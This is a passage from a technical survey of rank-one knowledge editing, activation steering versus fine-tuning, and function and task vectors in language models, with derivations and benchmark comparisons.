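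Several edits to the same subject make this harder. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) links poor generalisation in such cases to the use of C, and its method drops C. A plausible reason is that ROME's gate, as in the two-coordinate example, relies on a coordinate that is usually small, so a change of wording that moves this coordinate slightly would change the gate a lot.

### Editing facts through the activations

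Activation edits can also have a gate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, edit facts with ReFT, the low-rank activation edit described earlier, and with their own variant, BaFT. Every input passes through the edited weights in a weight edit, but a rank-one edit shifts each one by p(q·x), which can be close to zero. They therefore overstate the difference between the two kinds of edit when they say, as part of their motivation, that weight edits affect all inputs indiscriminately.

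Their theorem is more useful because it shows what is wrong with a linear gate. They assume that each piece of knowledge occupies a small ball in activation space, within which the model gives the same answer. An edit that generalises must move the whole ball around the old activation h₀ into the ball around some target t. Suppose every ball has radius 1, and h₀ and t are 10 apart. ReFT's map is linear apart from a constant, so if it sends every point within 1 of h₀ to within 1 of t, it also sends every point within 2 of h₀ to within 2 of t. If an unrelated fact's activation is 2 away from h₀, the edit therefore moves it by at least 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, far outside its own ball.

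Similarly, the gate of a rank-one weight edit, q·x, can't stay close to 1 for small changes to x in every direction around k\* and then drop to 0 for slightly larger ones.

BaFT therefore makes the gate nonlinear:

h becomes h + Σₖ wₖ(h) rₖ(aₖ·h + bₖ − rₖ·h)

Each rₖ is one direction of the edit, and aₖ and bₖ set the activation's new coordinate along it. The weight wₖ(h) is a trained nonlinear function of the activation with values between 0 and 1. If every weight equals 1, the edit is the same as LoReFT.

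Liu and colleagues compared these methods on questions from the zsRE dataset, making edits to Llama 2 7B one after another. The table gives efficacy, generalisation and locality, in that order, as percentages. Locality here means giving the original answer to unrelated questions.

| Method | After 1 edit | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 / 91 / 98 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| GRACE | 98 / 8 / 100 | 97 / 8 / 100 |
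| ReFT | 100 / 95 / 94 | 58 / 56 / 73 |
| BaFT | 100 / 94 / 97 | 63 / 60 / 98 |

GRACE stores its edits in a growing list and applies one only when the current activation is close enough to a stored activation. This test is so strict that GRACE leaves other answers unchanged but misses nearly all paraphrases of the edited prompts. BaFT handles paraphrases much better and preserves unrelated answers almost as well.

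Most of BaFT's gain in locality over ReFT came from training its nonlinear gate on examples of unrelated knowledge. After 100 edits, ReFT had a locality of 84%. Adding the gate, which gives each direction its own weight, raised this only to 86%. The gate also makes it possible to train the weights to be low on unrelated examples, which raised locality to 98% but lowered efficacy and generalisation by four points each.

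Cao and colleagues' method, MEGA, applies a trained map to the activations only when a separate detector classifies the prompt as concerning the edited fact. In GPT-2 XL, it scored 93% on paraphrases, compared with 80% for ROME, with nearly the same locality. MEGA also scored 100% on two sets of prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, while ROME scored 36% and 7%. Cao and colleagues tested only single edits, so it isn't clear how well the detector would work with thousands.

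### Where rank-one fact editing stands

ROME works well for a single fact but fails after repeated edits. The gate formula suggests that this happens because each edit also slightly shifts the output on other text, and these shifts add up. ROME also computes C only once, from ordinary text, so nothing in the formula specifically protects the keys of earlier edits.

MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads many edits over several layers and computes them together. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), MEMIT edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 17.80 to 17.90, while ROME did more damage. But *Moir* (2026) reports that MEMIT's efficacy on OLMo-2 7B fell from 89% after 1,000 simultaneous edits to 60% after 5,000, and the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 64% to 1%.

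Results for sequential edits vary more. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) reports that MEMIT scores between 76% and 85% on its zsRE measures, while ROME scores below 2%. But Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT's efficacy had also fallen, to 4%, after 1,000 sequential edits to Llama 2 7B.

Even a successful edit may not carry over to ordinary use. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), reviewing the field, notes that success can decline when users ask natural questions and the model answers freely. Questions that combine an edited fact with another fact are especially hard. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some of ROME's failures to "hopping too late", where the model reaches the first fact too late for the layers that supply the second to use it. Storing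 the edit in several layers roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 percentage points.

The old fact may also survive the edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, removing selected weights with a trained mask often reversed ROME and MEMIT edits. For MEMIT, this held even when the mask covered only the last edited layer. One might expect this if the edit adds a shift that outweighs the old answer without erasing the information behind it.

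### Context as a rank-one edit, one input at a time

Rank-one edits also turn up in an account of how a prompt changes a model's behaviour. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare a transformer block's computation for one token x with and without some earlier text, such as a list of worked examples. Let a be the attention layer's output at that token without the extra text, and a + δ its output with it. Leaving skip connections aside, the next MLP multiplies this output by its first matrix W. To get the same result without the text, one needs a change M to the weights such that

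(W + M)a = W(a + δ)

The smallest such change is

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

This is a rank-one edit with p = Wδ and q = a/|a|². The gate equals 1 on a, so the edit adds Wδ, exactly the change the context would have made. With skip connections, the block's bias must also change by δ, because the attention output also bypasses the MLP. In a ten-layer transformer, the original model with the context and the edited model without it agreed to about one part in a million.

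The equality holds for one token at a time because both a and δ depend on x. Suppose another token has attention output a′ without the context and a′ + δ′ with it. The edit made for the first token adds Wδ(a·a′)/|a|² to the second token's result, but it would have to add Wδ′ to match the effect of the context. If a = (1, 0) and a′ = (0, 1), the edit adds nothing for the second token, regardless of δ′.

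A single higher-rank matrix can fit several tokens exactly if their vectors a are linearly independent. With more tokens than dimensions, an exact fit generally requires δ to be a linear function of a, and there is no reason to expect that with softmax attention. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed weight change can't in general represent a context exactly.

Equality on a single input is a weak requirement, because for any two nonzero vectors, some rank-one matrix maps the first to the second. A steering vector can meet a similar requirement. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, adding a suitable vector at chosen positions makes an attention layer's output for one query match what it would be with the prompt present. This vector also depends on the query.

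In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend the result to architectures such as Gemma and Llama. Their edited Gemma 3 1B produced the same tokens without the prompt as the original model did with it, provided they used enough numerical precision and recomputed the edits for every token. They caution that the equivalence doesn't show that transformers carry out such weight updates.

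In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) fit one fixed edit to many tokens at once. They use the average of δ as a constant vector, as is usual for a steering vector, and add the matrix that best reproduces the required changes to the MLP's input. On Gemma 3 1B, the fixed edit and the full prompt both reached 100% accuracy at adding and at multiplying short lists of numbers. The edit reached 93% at translating French words into English, compared with 97% for the prompt, but only 48% at naming a country's capital, compared with 79%. The same method stored an invented dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but accuracy fell significantly when the questions used a different template from the one used to compute the edit.

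## How closely trained activation edits match fine-tuning

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fine-tuned model, rather than a prompt, and examines which of the model's changes an edit to the activations could have made. Its analysis covers the gated MLPs used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The paper calls every activation edit "steering", even when the edit depends on the input. This report uses "steering vector" only for a constant vector, and "activation edit" for both constant and input-dependent edits.

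### A gated MLP under each kind of edit

A gated MLP computes two lists of numbers from its input and multiplies them entry by entry:

GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product and φ is a nonlinear function. We write a_g for W_g h, a_u for W_u h, and m for φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u. The vector m holds the neurons' activations, and W_d maps them back to the residual stream.

Suppose an activation edit changes the MLP's input by a small amount Δh. Then a_g changes by W_gΔh and a_u by W_uΔh. By the product rule, the output changes by approximately

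W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_uΔh)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

Both formulas are first-order, so they omit products of two small changes. The brackets have the same structure, so an activation edit reproduces the effects of ΔW_g and ΔW_u if a single Δh satisfies both W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h. The first formula has no counterpart to the term (ΔW_d)m.

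A one-neuron gated MLP shows why adding a constant to the input cannot always match a weight change. Let all three weights be 1 and let φ be ReLU, so that the output for a positive input h is h². Raising W_d by 10% adds 0.1h² to the output, which is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for inputs of 1, 2 and 3. Adding a constant 0.05 to the input changes the output by about 2h × 0.05, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This matches the weight change for an input of 1, but is only a third of the change required for an input of 3. Adding 0.05h instead would match all three to first order, but that edit depends on the input. The approximation is also accurate only for small edits. Adding 1 to an input of 1 raises the output by 3, whereas the formula predicts 2.

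How much an edit before the MLP can do depends on how freely Δh can vary. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a November 2025 blog post by Adila and Cooper, correctly argues that such an edit can only produce changes that are combinations of the columns of W_d. This normally rules nothing out, because W_d usually has several times more columns than rows, and its columns span the whole stream. The harder problem is that the effect of Δh passes through a matrix that differs from input to input. To produce (ΔW_d)m everywhere, the edit would have to reverse a different matrix for each token.

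### After the MLP and at the end of the block

An edit that adds δ to the MLP's output avoids this problem because it changes the output directly, without passing through a nonlinearity. If δ were unrestricted, the edit could match the effect of any change to the MLP's weights.

Fine-tuning usually changes attention as well, and the attention output reaches the end of the block partly through the skip connection, which bypasses the MLP. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* analyses these changes in a simplified, linear form of attention. In this form, a rank-one edit to the value or output matrix always shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction, but when the edit is to the query or key matrix, the direction of the shift depends on the context, so a fixed direction may match it badly.

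Adila and colleagues therefore place their edit at the end of the block, where it reads the sum of the skip connection and the MLP output. To support this choice, they show that the MLP output of a Llama model on Winogrande, a fill-in-the-blank task, is between 40% and 70% of the size of the block's output. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the change made by fine-tuning passes through the skip connection and how much through the MLP.

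A steering vector has the same effect in either of these two places, because it enters the same sum. The place matters only when the edit depends on its input. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every token, so an edit that depends only on this output has to add the same vector each time. An edit at the end of the block can still use s, the state carried by the skip connection. But if the MLP output cancelled s, their sum would be zero, and only an edit after the MLP would have a nonzero input.

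Adila and colleagues calculate how well a linear edit at the end of the block can imitate one placed after the MLP. Collect the MLP outputs for many tokens in a matrix X and the states on the skip connection in Y. If the edit after the MLP is a matrix A_p, the best edit A at the end of the block has a relative error of

min over A of |A(X + Y) − A_pX|² / |A_pX|² = Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²) sin²θᵢ

The σᵢ are the singular values of A_pX, which measure how strongly each pattern of variation across the tokens contributes to the edit. The angle θᵢ is zero when the same pattern is available in X + Y and 90 degrees when it is absent. If two patterns have squared singular values of 3 and 1, and only the first is available, the error is 1/4. So the edit at the end of the block has little error as long as the MLP and the skip connection don't cancel or mask each other.

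### The oracle

To give an activation edit something to aim at, Adila and colleagues define what they call the oracle:

δ_oracle = h_FT − h_base

The oracle is the fine-tuned model's state at a given layer minus the original model's state at that layer, for the same token. Adding it to the original state gives the fine-tuned state. The oracle is not useful as a method, because computing it requires running the fine-tuned model, but it specifies the shift that an edit would have to produce at each layer. A steering vector would be enough if the oracle were the same for every token, and a linear activation edit would be enough if the oracle were a linear function of the original state.

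Their trained edit has the form

h becomes h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ reads r directions and W₂ writes r directions. In the linear version φ does nothing. They put one such edit at the end of every block, while ReFT's designers treat the choice of layers as something to search for, and they drop ReFT's requirement that some of its directions be perpendicular.

### One vector or a rank-8 map

The experiments cover four models and six tasks: Winogrande, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and ListOps (evaluating nested operations on lists). For each method, Adila and colleagues chose one of five learning rates using a validation set. They then averaged five runs for every method except full fine-tuning, which had only one.

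One comparison keeps the location of the edit fixed and changes only its form. Each layer has either a single trained vector or a linear map of rank 8. The table gives accuracies in per cent. All averages and differences here are calculated from the individual accuracies, because some differences printed in the paper don't match them.

| Model | Task | One vector per layer | Rank-8 map per layer | Full fine-tuning |
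|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | average of six | 54.3 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ListOps | 64.6 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | average of six | 46.1 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | ListOps | 61.9 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | average of six | 70.3 | 72.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | ListOps | 65.3 | 74.0 | 77.1 |

Constant vectors trained in every layer score surprisingly close to full fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B they averaged 68.2, compared with 69.6 for full fine-tuning, and they matched it on some tasks, such as Winogrande, where they scored 86.6 against 86.4.

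The clearest exception is ListOps with Qwen 3 4B, where the vector scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning and the rank-8 map recovered 8.7 of those points. Scores varied by less than half a point between runs, so noise doesn't explain the difference. A rank-8 map has 16 times as many trainable numbers as a vector, but a constant edit at this point in the network needs only one number per entry in the stream, which the vector already has. The map's gain over the vector must therefore come from letting the edit depend on the input, unless the map is simply easier to train.

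A rank-one map, which adds a single direction with a strength that depends on the input, scored 63.6 on ListOps, slightly below the vector. The gain on ListOps therefore seems to need a shift whose direction can also change with the input. Averaged over the six tasks, the rank-one map beat the vector by 3.1 points on Gemma and 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, but scored 0.3 points lower on Llama 3.2 1B.

On ListOps, the vectors scored between 61.9 and 66.4 in all four models. Full fine-tuning scored only one or two points higher in the Llama models, and Qwen was the only model in which it went far beyond that range. A constant vector may elicit a partial way of solving these expressions, and improving further may require a change in the computation, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

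Other differences in the tables are weaker evidence. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so the rank-8 map's lead of about 5 points on the two smallest models is about 14 questions. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, Gemma stays within two points of 50%, close to guessing, under every edit at the end of the block and under full fine-tuning. The main tables also omit the accuracy of the untrained models, so readers can't calculate what share of fine-tuning's improvement a vector achieved.

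### Comparisons with other methods

The rank-8 map trains about 0.04% of the parameters on the three smaller models and stays within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. The abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* on the ICML site gives this gap as 0.4% to 1.5%. A rank-8 LoRA, which trains roughly ten times as many parameters, scored 1.9 points below the map on Llama 3.2 1B and 1.0 below on Gemma. On Qwen it scored 1.7 points above the map and also beat full fine-tuning, so the abstract's claim that the new edit consistently outperforms LoRA is too strong.

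With the same number of trainable parameters, ReFT did much worse, with averages between 2.7 and 10.9 points below full fine-tuning. This gap isn't clear evidence that the end of the block is a better place to edit. The blog post classes ReFT as an edit after the MLP, whereas the later paper describes it as working on the residual stream. The two methods also differ in other ways. Adila and colleagues ran ReFT in all layers but only at selected prompt positions, while a module at the end of each block would ordinarily process every token. They acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the gains from the place of the edit from the gains from editing every layer.

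The baselines with the fewest parameters were LoFiT, which learns vectors for attention heads, and JoLA, which also learns where to apply its edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged 8.9 and 8.7 points below full fine-tuning, while the vectors added at the end of each block averaged 1.4 points below. Much of this gap came from Winogrande, where both baselines scored at chance level. Without that task, each baseline trailed full fine-tuning by 3.2 points and the end-of-block vectors trailed by 1.7. On Gemma and Qwen, LoFiT averaged slightly higher than the end-of-block vectors, so adding fixed vectors at the end of the block has no consistent advantage over adding them to attention heads.

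Two further experiments used less structured training. After instruction tuning on about 52,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 11.5% of the time with full fine-tuning, 11.3% with a nonlinear rank-16 edit, 11.0% with a linear one, and 11.0% with ReFT at the same size in every layer. The standard errors are around half a point, so these four results are indistinguishable, and ReFT no longer does worse than the other methods. With reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.2% to 84.3% with the linear rank-8 edit and to 81.5% with LoRA.

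### Matching the score without matching the model

Adila and colleagues conclude that linear edits largely suffice, but an earlier blog post by Adila and Cooper reported a less encouraging result. They collected oracle vectors, which made the edited model's next-word probabilities match the fine-tuned model's perfectly, and found that these vectors lay close to a small number of directions. They then replaced the oracle with the best linear function from the original states to these vectors. With this function, the edited model's probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, and often slightly further.

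The two results are compatible because shifts can lie in a few directions without depending linearly on the input. For example, suppose the oracle is |x|u, where u is a fixed direction and x is one coordinate of the state, distributed symmetrically around zero. Every shift lies along u, so the oracle has rank one. But the best multiple of x for predicting |x| is zero, so a linear fit would capture none of the variation.

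The tests also measured different things. The blog post's test compared the edited model's probabilities with the fine-tuned model's, using an edit fitted to the fine-tuned activations. The later experiments trained the edits in all layers together to produce correct answers, whether or not the resulting activations matched those of a fine-tuned model. The evidence supports the claim that linear edits can reach similar accuracy on these tasks, but it doesn't show that they reproduce what fine-tuning did inside the model.

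The claim that nonlinear edits are more accurate than linear ones rests on a narrow comparison. Adila and Cooper had reported that nonlinear edits usually did better in models of about 4 billion parameters, with Winogrande as a notable exception. The paper's test of nonlinearity across four sizes of Qwen 3 uses only Winogrande, where the two versions performed about equally in models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. The instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning results favour the nonlinear edit by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, so any general advantage may be small.

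An independent experiment tried to turn fine-tuning into constants directly. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained LoRAs for three styles: answering through an elaborate analogy, answering in bullet points, and using archaic, sophisticated language. They multiplied each LoRA by a strength s and took the first-order change in a layer's activation as s rises from zero:

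h(x, s) ≈ h(x) + J(x)s

The shift J(x) depends on the input x, so the steering vector is the average of J(x) over many prompts. The bound on the error from averaging is small when J(x) changes slowly with x and the inputs are close together.

They asked for every combination of the three styles, adding LoRAs or vectors together where necessary, and used a trained classifier to check each output. These are the percentages of requested styles that appeared:

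| Model | LoRA weights | Averaged shifts, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5 | 33.7 |

The vectors reproduced some styles better than others. On Gemma, sophisticated language appeared in 50% of the relevant outputs with the LoRA weights and in 45% with the vectors, but analogies fell from 62% to 0.3%. Mistral also lost its analogies, while Qwen kept most of them. A constant vector may work so badly for analogies because an analogy has to fit the question, though Qwen's result shows that a constant vector can sometimes be enough.

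These scores are a lower limit on what constant vectors can do, because Kunda and colleagues never trained the vectors to produce the styles. The vectors also contain errors from averaging over prompts and from treating the effect of s as linear. At a single layer, they still scored higher than vectors made by contrasting activations in the manner of Panickssery and colleagues, with 55.4, 40.7 and 31.8 on the three models compared with 24.5, 31.6 and 26.2. When Kunda and colleagues trained correction terms that make the combined shifts vary less between prompts, the all-layer score rose to 81.2 on Qwen but by less than three points on the other two models.

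### Editing weights and activations together

So far the question has been how well one kind of edit can imitate the other. Adila and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified block, each can do something the other can't. Let the block compute x + WF(x), where x arrives by the skip connection and F(x) holds the activations of neurons that stay fixed. Changing W gives

x + (W + ΔW)F(x)

which leaves the skip term x as it was. A linear activation edit D at the end of the block gives

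(I + D)(x + WF(x))

where I is the identity matrix. This changes x, but it applies the same transformation to the MLP term.

Their example has one dimension and one neuron, and the block computes x + ReLU(x). The output is 2x for positive inputs and x for negative ones. Changing the neuron's output weight to α, multiplying the block's output by β, or doing both has these effects:

| Edit | Output for x > 0 | Output for x < 0 |
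|---|---|---|
| None | 2x | x |
| Weight edit | (1 + α)x | x |
| Linear activation edit | 2βx | βx |
| Both | β(1 + α)x | βx |

Suppose the new task is to output the absolute value of x, which is x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones. The weight edit can't change the output for negative inputs, and the activation edit always keeps the slope for positive inputs at twice the slope for negative ones, so neither works alone. Together they succeed with β = −1 and α = −2. A steering vector added at the end of the block would change neither slope.

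The general case works the same way. To obtain Ax + BF(x) for given matrices A and B, choose D so that I + D = A, and ΔW so that W + ΔW = A⁻¹B. This requires A to have an inverse. (The printed proof has (A − I)⁻¹ here, which is a slip.)

The limit on weight edits depends on keeping the neurons fixed. If the MLP also had a neuron that computes ReLU(−x), a weight edit could produce the absolute value by itself, as x + 2ReLU(−x). Full fine-tuning can change the input weights of thousands of neurons, so the result applies most directly to retraining a single output matrix.

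Training a LoRA and an activation edit together gave little benefit at first, because both learned nearly the same thing. Let R be the errors the model still makes on the training examples, Y the block outputs and F the neuron activations. At the start of training, the activation edit grows in proportion to RYᵀ and the weight edit in proportion to RFᵀ. The output directions of both edits come from R, so if the same errors dominate both products, the two edits start by correcting the same errors. In three layers of a Llama model trained on Winogrande, the 50 leading output directions of the two matrices matched almost one to one.

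To prevent this, Adila and colleagues force the edits to write in perpendicular directions. If the columns of V are perpendicular, have length one and span everything the LoRA can write, they replace W₂ with

(I − VVᵀ)W₂

For example, if the LoRA writes along (1, 0) and the activation edit along (0.6, 0.8), the projection leaves the activation edit with (0, 0.8). After this projection, the shifts from the two edits were nearly uncorrelated, which the projection makes almost inevitable. The size of the remaining activation edit is more informative, because the projection could have removed most of the edit but left a substantial part.

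Over three models and three tasks, the constraint improved on unconstrained joint training in seven of nine cases, by 0.7 points on average. The evidence that joint training beats editing the weights alone is weaker. The largest gain that Adila and colleagues cite is 3.8 points, on BoolQ with Llama 3.2 1B, where the joint edit scored 88.5% and a rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. The activation edit alone scored 86.2%, and a rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more trainable parameters than the joint edit, scored 88.4%. The joint edit beat the rank-16 LoRA in five of the nine cases, by at most 0.6 points. It tied in one and did worse in three, including by 5 points on Winogrande with Llama 3.2 1B, where LoRA results varied widely between runs.

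## Which input-output tasks a single function vector can trigger

Adila and colleagues had to train their vectors, but function vectors and task vectors need no training. Researchers compute them from the model's activations on a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt with worked examples. The vector is the same whatever question comes next, so if it makes the model translate "dog" as "chien" and "cat" as "chat", the difference between the two answers must come from the model's own layers.

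### Extraction and first results

Todd and colleagues build a function vector from the attention heads that most help restore the correct answer on prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. They average each head's output over 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks levels off once the vector includes about ten heads. They add the vector at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the layers.

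On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test included only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples in the prompt, so these figures give the share of few-shot performance that the vector recovers. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole hidden state instead of a vector built from selected heads, GPT-J reached only 9.5%.

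The vectors also worked in prompts that were very different from the originals. After the words 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 68% with it.

Hendel and colleagues overwrite the state at the arrow instead of adding to it, and they choose the layer by trying each one on a development set. On 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven open models, prompts with their task vectors kept 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% for the same prompts without the vectors.

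In the same paper, the model usually followed the task vector when it conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one case the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense, but the vector came from a prompt that turned verbs into gerunds. The model produced the gerund 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

### Offsets and linear maps

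Todd and colleagues' antonym vector made GPT-J produce opposites 48% of the time, and they point out that a simple offset between words can't explain this. An offset could work for capitals. If the step from "France" to "Paris" were the same as the step from "Italy" to "Rome", adding that step to any country would give its capital. For antonyms, adding an offset v to "big" would have to give "small", and adding v to "small" would have to give "big". Adding v twice would then lead back to "big", so 2v = 0 and v does nothing.

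Function vectors worked when added in early and middle layers but had almost no effect in late ones. An offset between words should work just as well in late layers, so this is further evidence that function vectors are not offsets. Later layers must therefore do most of the computation that turns the question into the answer.

A function vector does more than raise the scores of likely answers. Todd and colleagues multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises most. For capitals, these were cities such as Moscow and Bangkok, but for French they were nonsense. They then trained a replacement vector to raise the scores of the same top 100 tokens to the same degree. The replacement scored 58% on capitals (the original scored 83%), 5% on antonyms (originally 48%) and 5% on French (originally 45%). Matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens brought antonyms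 back to 40% and French to 42%, but this may only be because the two vectors had become similar, since matching so many scores leaves limited freedom in choosing a vector of 4,096 numbers.

The argument about antonyms leaves open whether an offset could supply capitals, because nobody asks for the capital of Paris. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, compared an offset with a full linear map on 47 relations of this kind, such as the instrument a musician plays. Let s be a middle-layer state at the subject's last token, for instance at "Davis" in "Miles Davis", and let o be the final state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The two candidates are

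offset: o ≈ s + b

linear map with an offset: o ≈ Ws + b

To find W, they compute the Jacobian for each of eight examples of a relation. This matrix describes how each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. W is the average of these matrices, and b is the average of o − Ws. They multiply W by a constant greater than one because the Jacobian underestimates how much o changes. They then apply the map to new subjects and count how often its top prediction matches the model's.

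In GPT-J, the linear map matched the model's output more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. The offset alone did worse on all four types of relation: factual, commonsense, linguistic and biased associations, such as the gender associated with an occupation.

A small example suggests why. Suppose one coordinate of a country's state encodes its capital, another encodes its language, and the model reads its answer from a third. For a question about capitals, W can copy the first coordinate into the third, and for a question about languages it can copy the second. An offset adds the same number to the third coordinate for every country, so it can't add information that differs between France and Italy.

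A function vector is constant, like the offset, but it is added much earlier in the model. Hernandez and colleagues read the answer directly from s + b, whereas Todd and colleagues add their vector to a state that the later layers of GPT-J still process. Those layers can apply W, so to produce capitals, the vector only has to select which relation they apply. This would explain how a constant vector reached 83% on a task that an offset handles poorly.

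For changes of word form, such as singular to plural, even b may be unnecessary. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, used the product Ws alone and matched the model's predictions about 90% of the time. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations and concluded that the maps extract coarse properties that recur across relations. Having a separate W for each relation therefore doesn't mean that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

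For other relations, the linear map reproduces the model's answers poorly. One example is the chief executives of companies, some of whom GPT-J can name correctly. The project's web page, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs* (2024), suggests that the model has to use a nonlinear procedure because most of these relations have names of people or companies as answers, and there are too many names for one state to encode.

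More recent evidence suggests that linear structure is more widespread. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a rank-512 linear map with an offset for each relation and tested it on new subjects. It found linear structure even where the Jacobian method had not. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Averaged over models, it ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. But a trained map can show that s contains the answer without showing that the model extracts it linearly. The Jacobian comes from the model's own computation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

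### A task vector as one worked example

A function vector can trigger the antonym task, which runs in both directions ("hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot"). But Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector can't trigger most two-way tasks, because it acts like a single worked example.

They start with a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Each example in its prompt is a pair of vectors, x and y, and an unknown matrix turns every x into its y. From n examples, a trained attention layer in effect estimates this matrix as

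W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

up to a constant factor, and answers a new query x with Wx. Each example adds a matrix of rank one, so n examples can give W a rank of up to n.

Dong and colleagues then add arrow tokens between x and y. They prove that the training problem has solutions in which the state at an arrow becomes a weighted sum of the examples:

x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

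The small models learned weights that closely matched this structure. Inserting this state into a prompt without examples makes it the only pair there, so the estimate becomes W = ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, no matter how many examples went into the sum.

Suppose the task is to swap (1, 0) and (0, 1). With both examples in the prompt, W has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it swaps the two vectors. Adding the examples together before computing W gives x̄ = (1, 1) and ȳ = (1, 1). Every entry of W is then 1, so both queries get the answer (1, 1), an even mixture of the two correct answers.

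No choice of weights avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues prove that if x and y are nonzero, a rank-one W with y = Wx and x = Wy exists only when y = x or y = −x. The proof is short. Write W = abᵀ, so that W turns any vector z into a(b·z). Both x and y are outputs of W, which makes them multiples of a, say x = sa and y = ta. Then

y = Wx gives t = s(a·b)

x = Wy gives s = t(a·b)

Substituting the first line into the second gives s = s(a·b)². Since s isn't zero, a·b is either 1 or −1, and y is either x or −x. Conversely, W = xxᵀ/|x|² works when y = x, and its negative works when y = −x.

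This doesn't contradict the earlier rank-one edit that swapped upper and lower case by turning h into h − 2u(u·h). In that edit, the rank-one matrix only added a correction and the skip connection carried h forward, so the full map was I − 2uuᵀ, which has full rank. In the simplified transformer, W has to produce the whole answer.

### Two-way tasks in Llama 7B

To test the prediction on a real model, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. A prompt for swapping case might contain "a → A" and "B → b", and then ask about "D". These are the accuracies of Llama 7B, first with ten examples in the prompt and then with a task vector:

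| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| "go" to "going" | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| "go" to "went" | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
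| "go" to "gone" | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | | | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | | | 0.83 / 0.73 |

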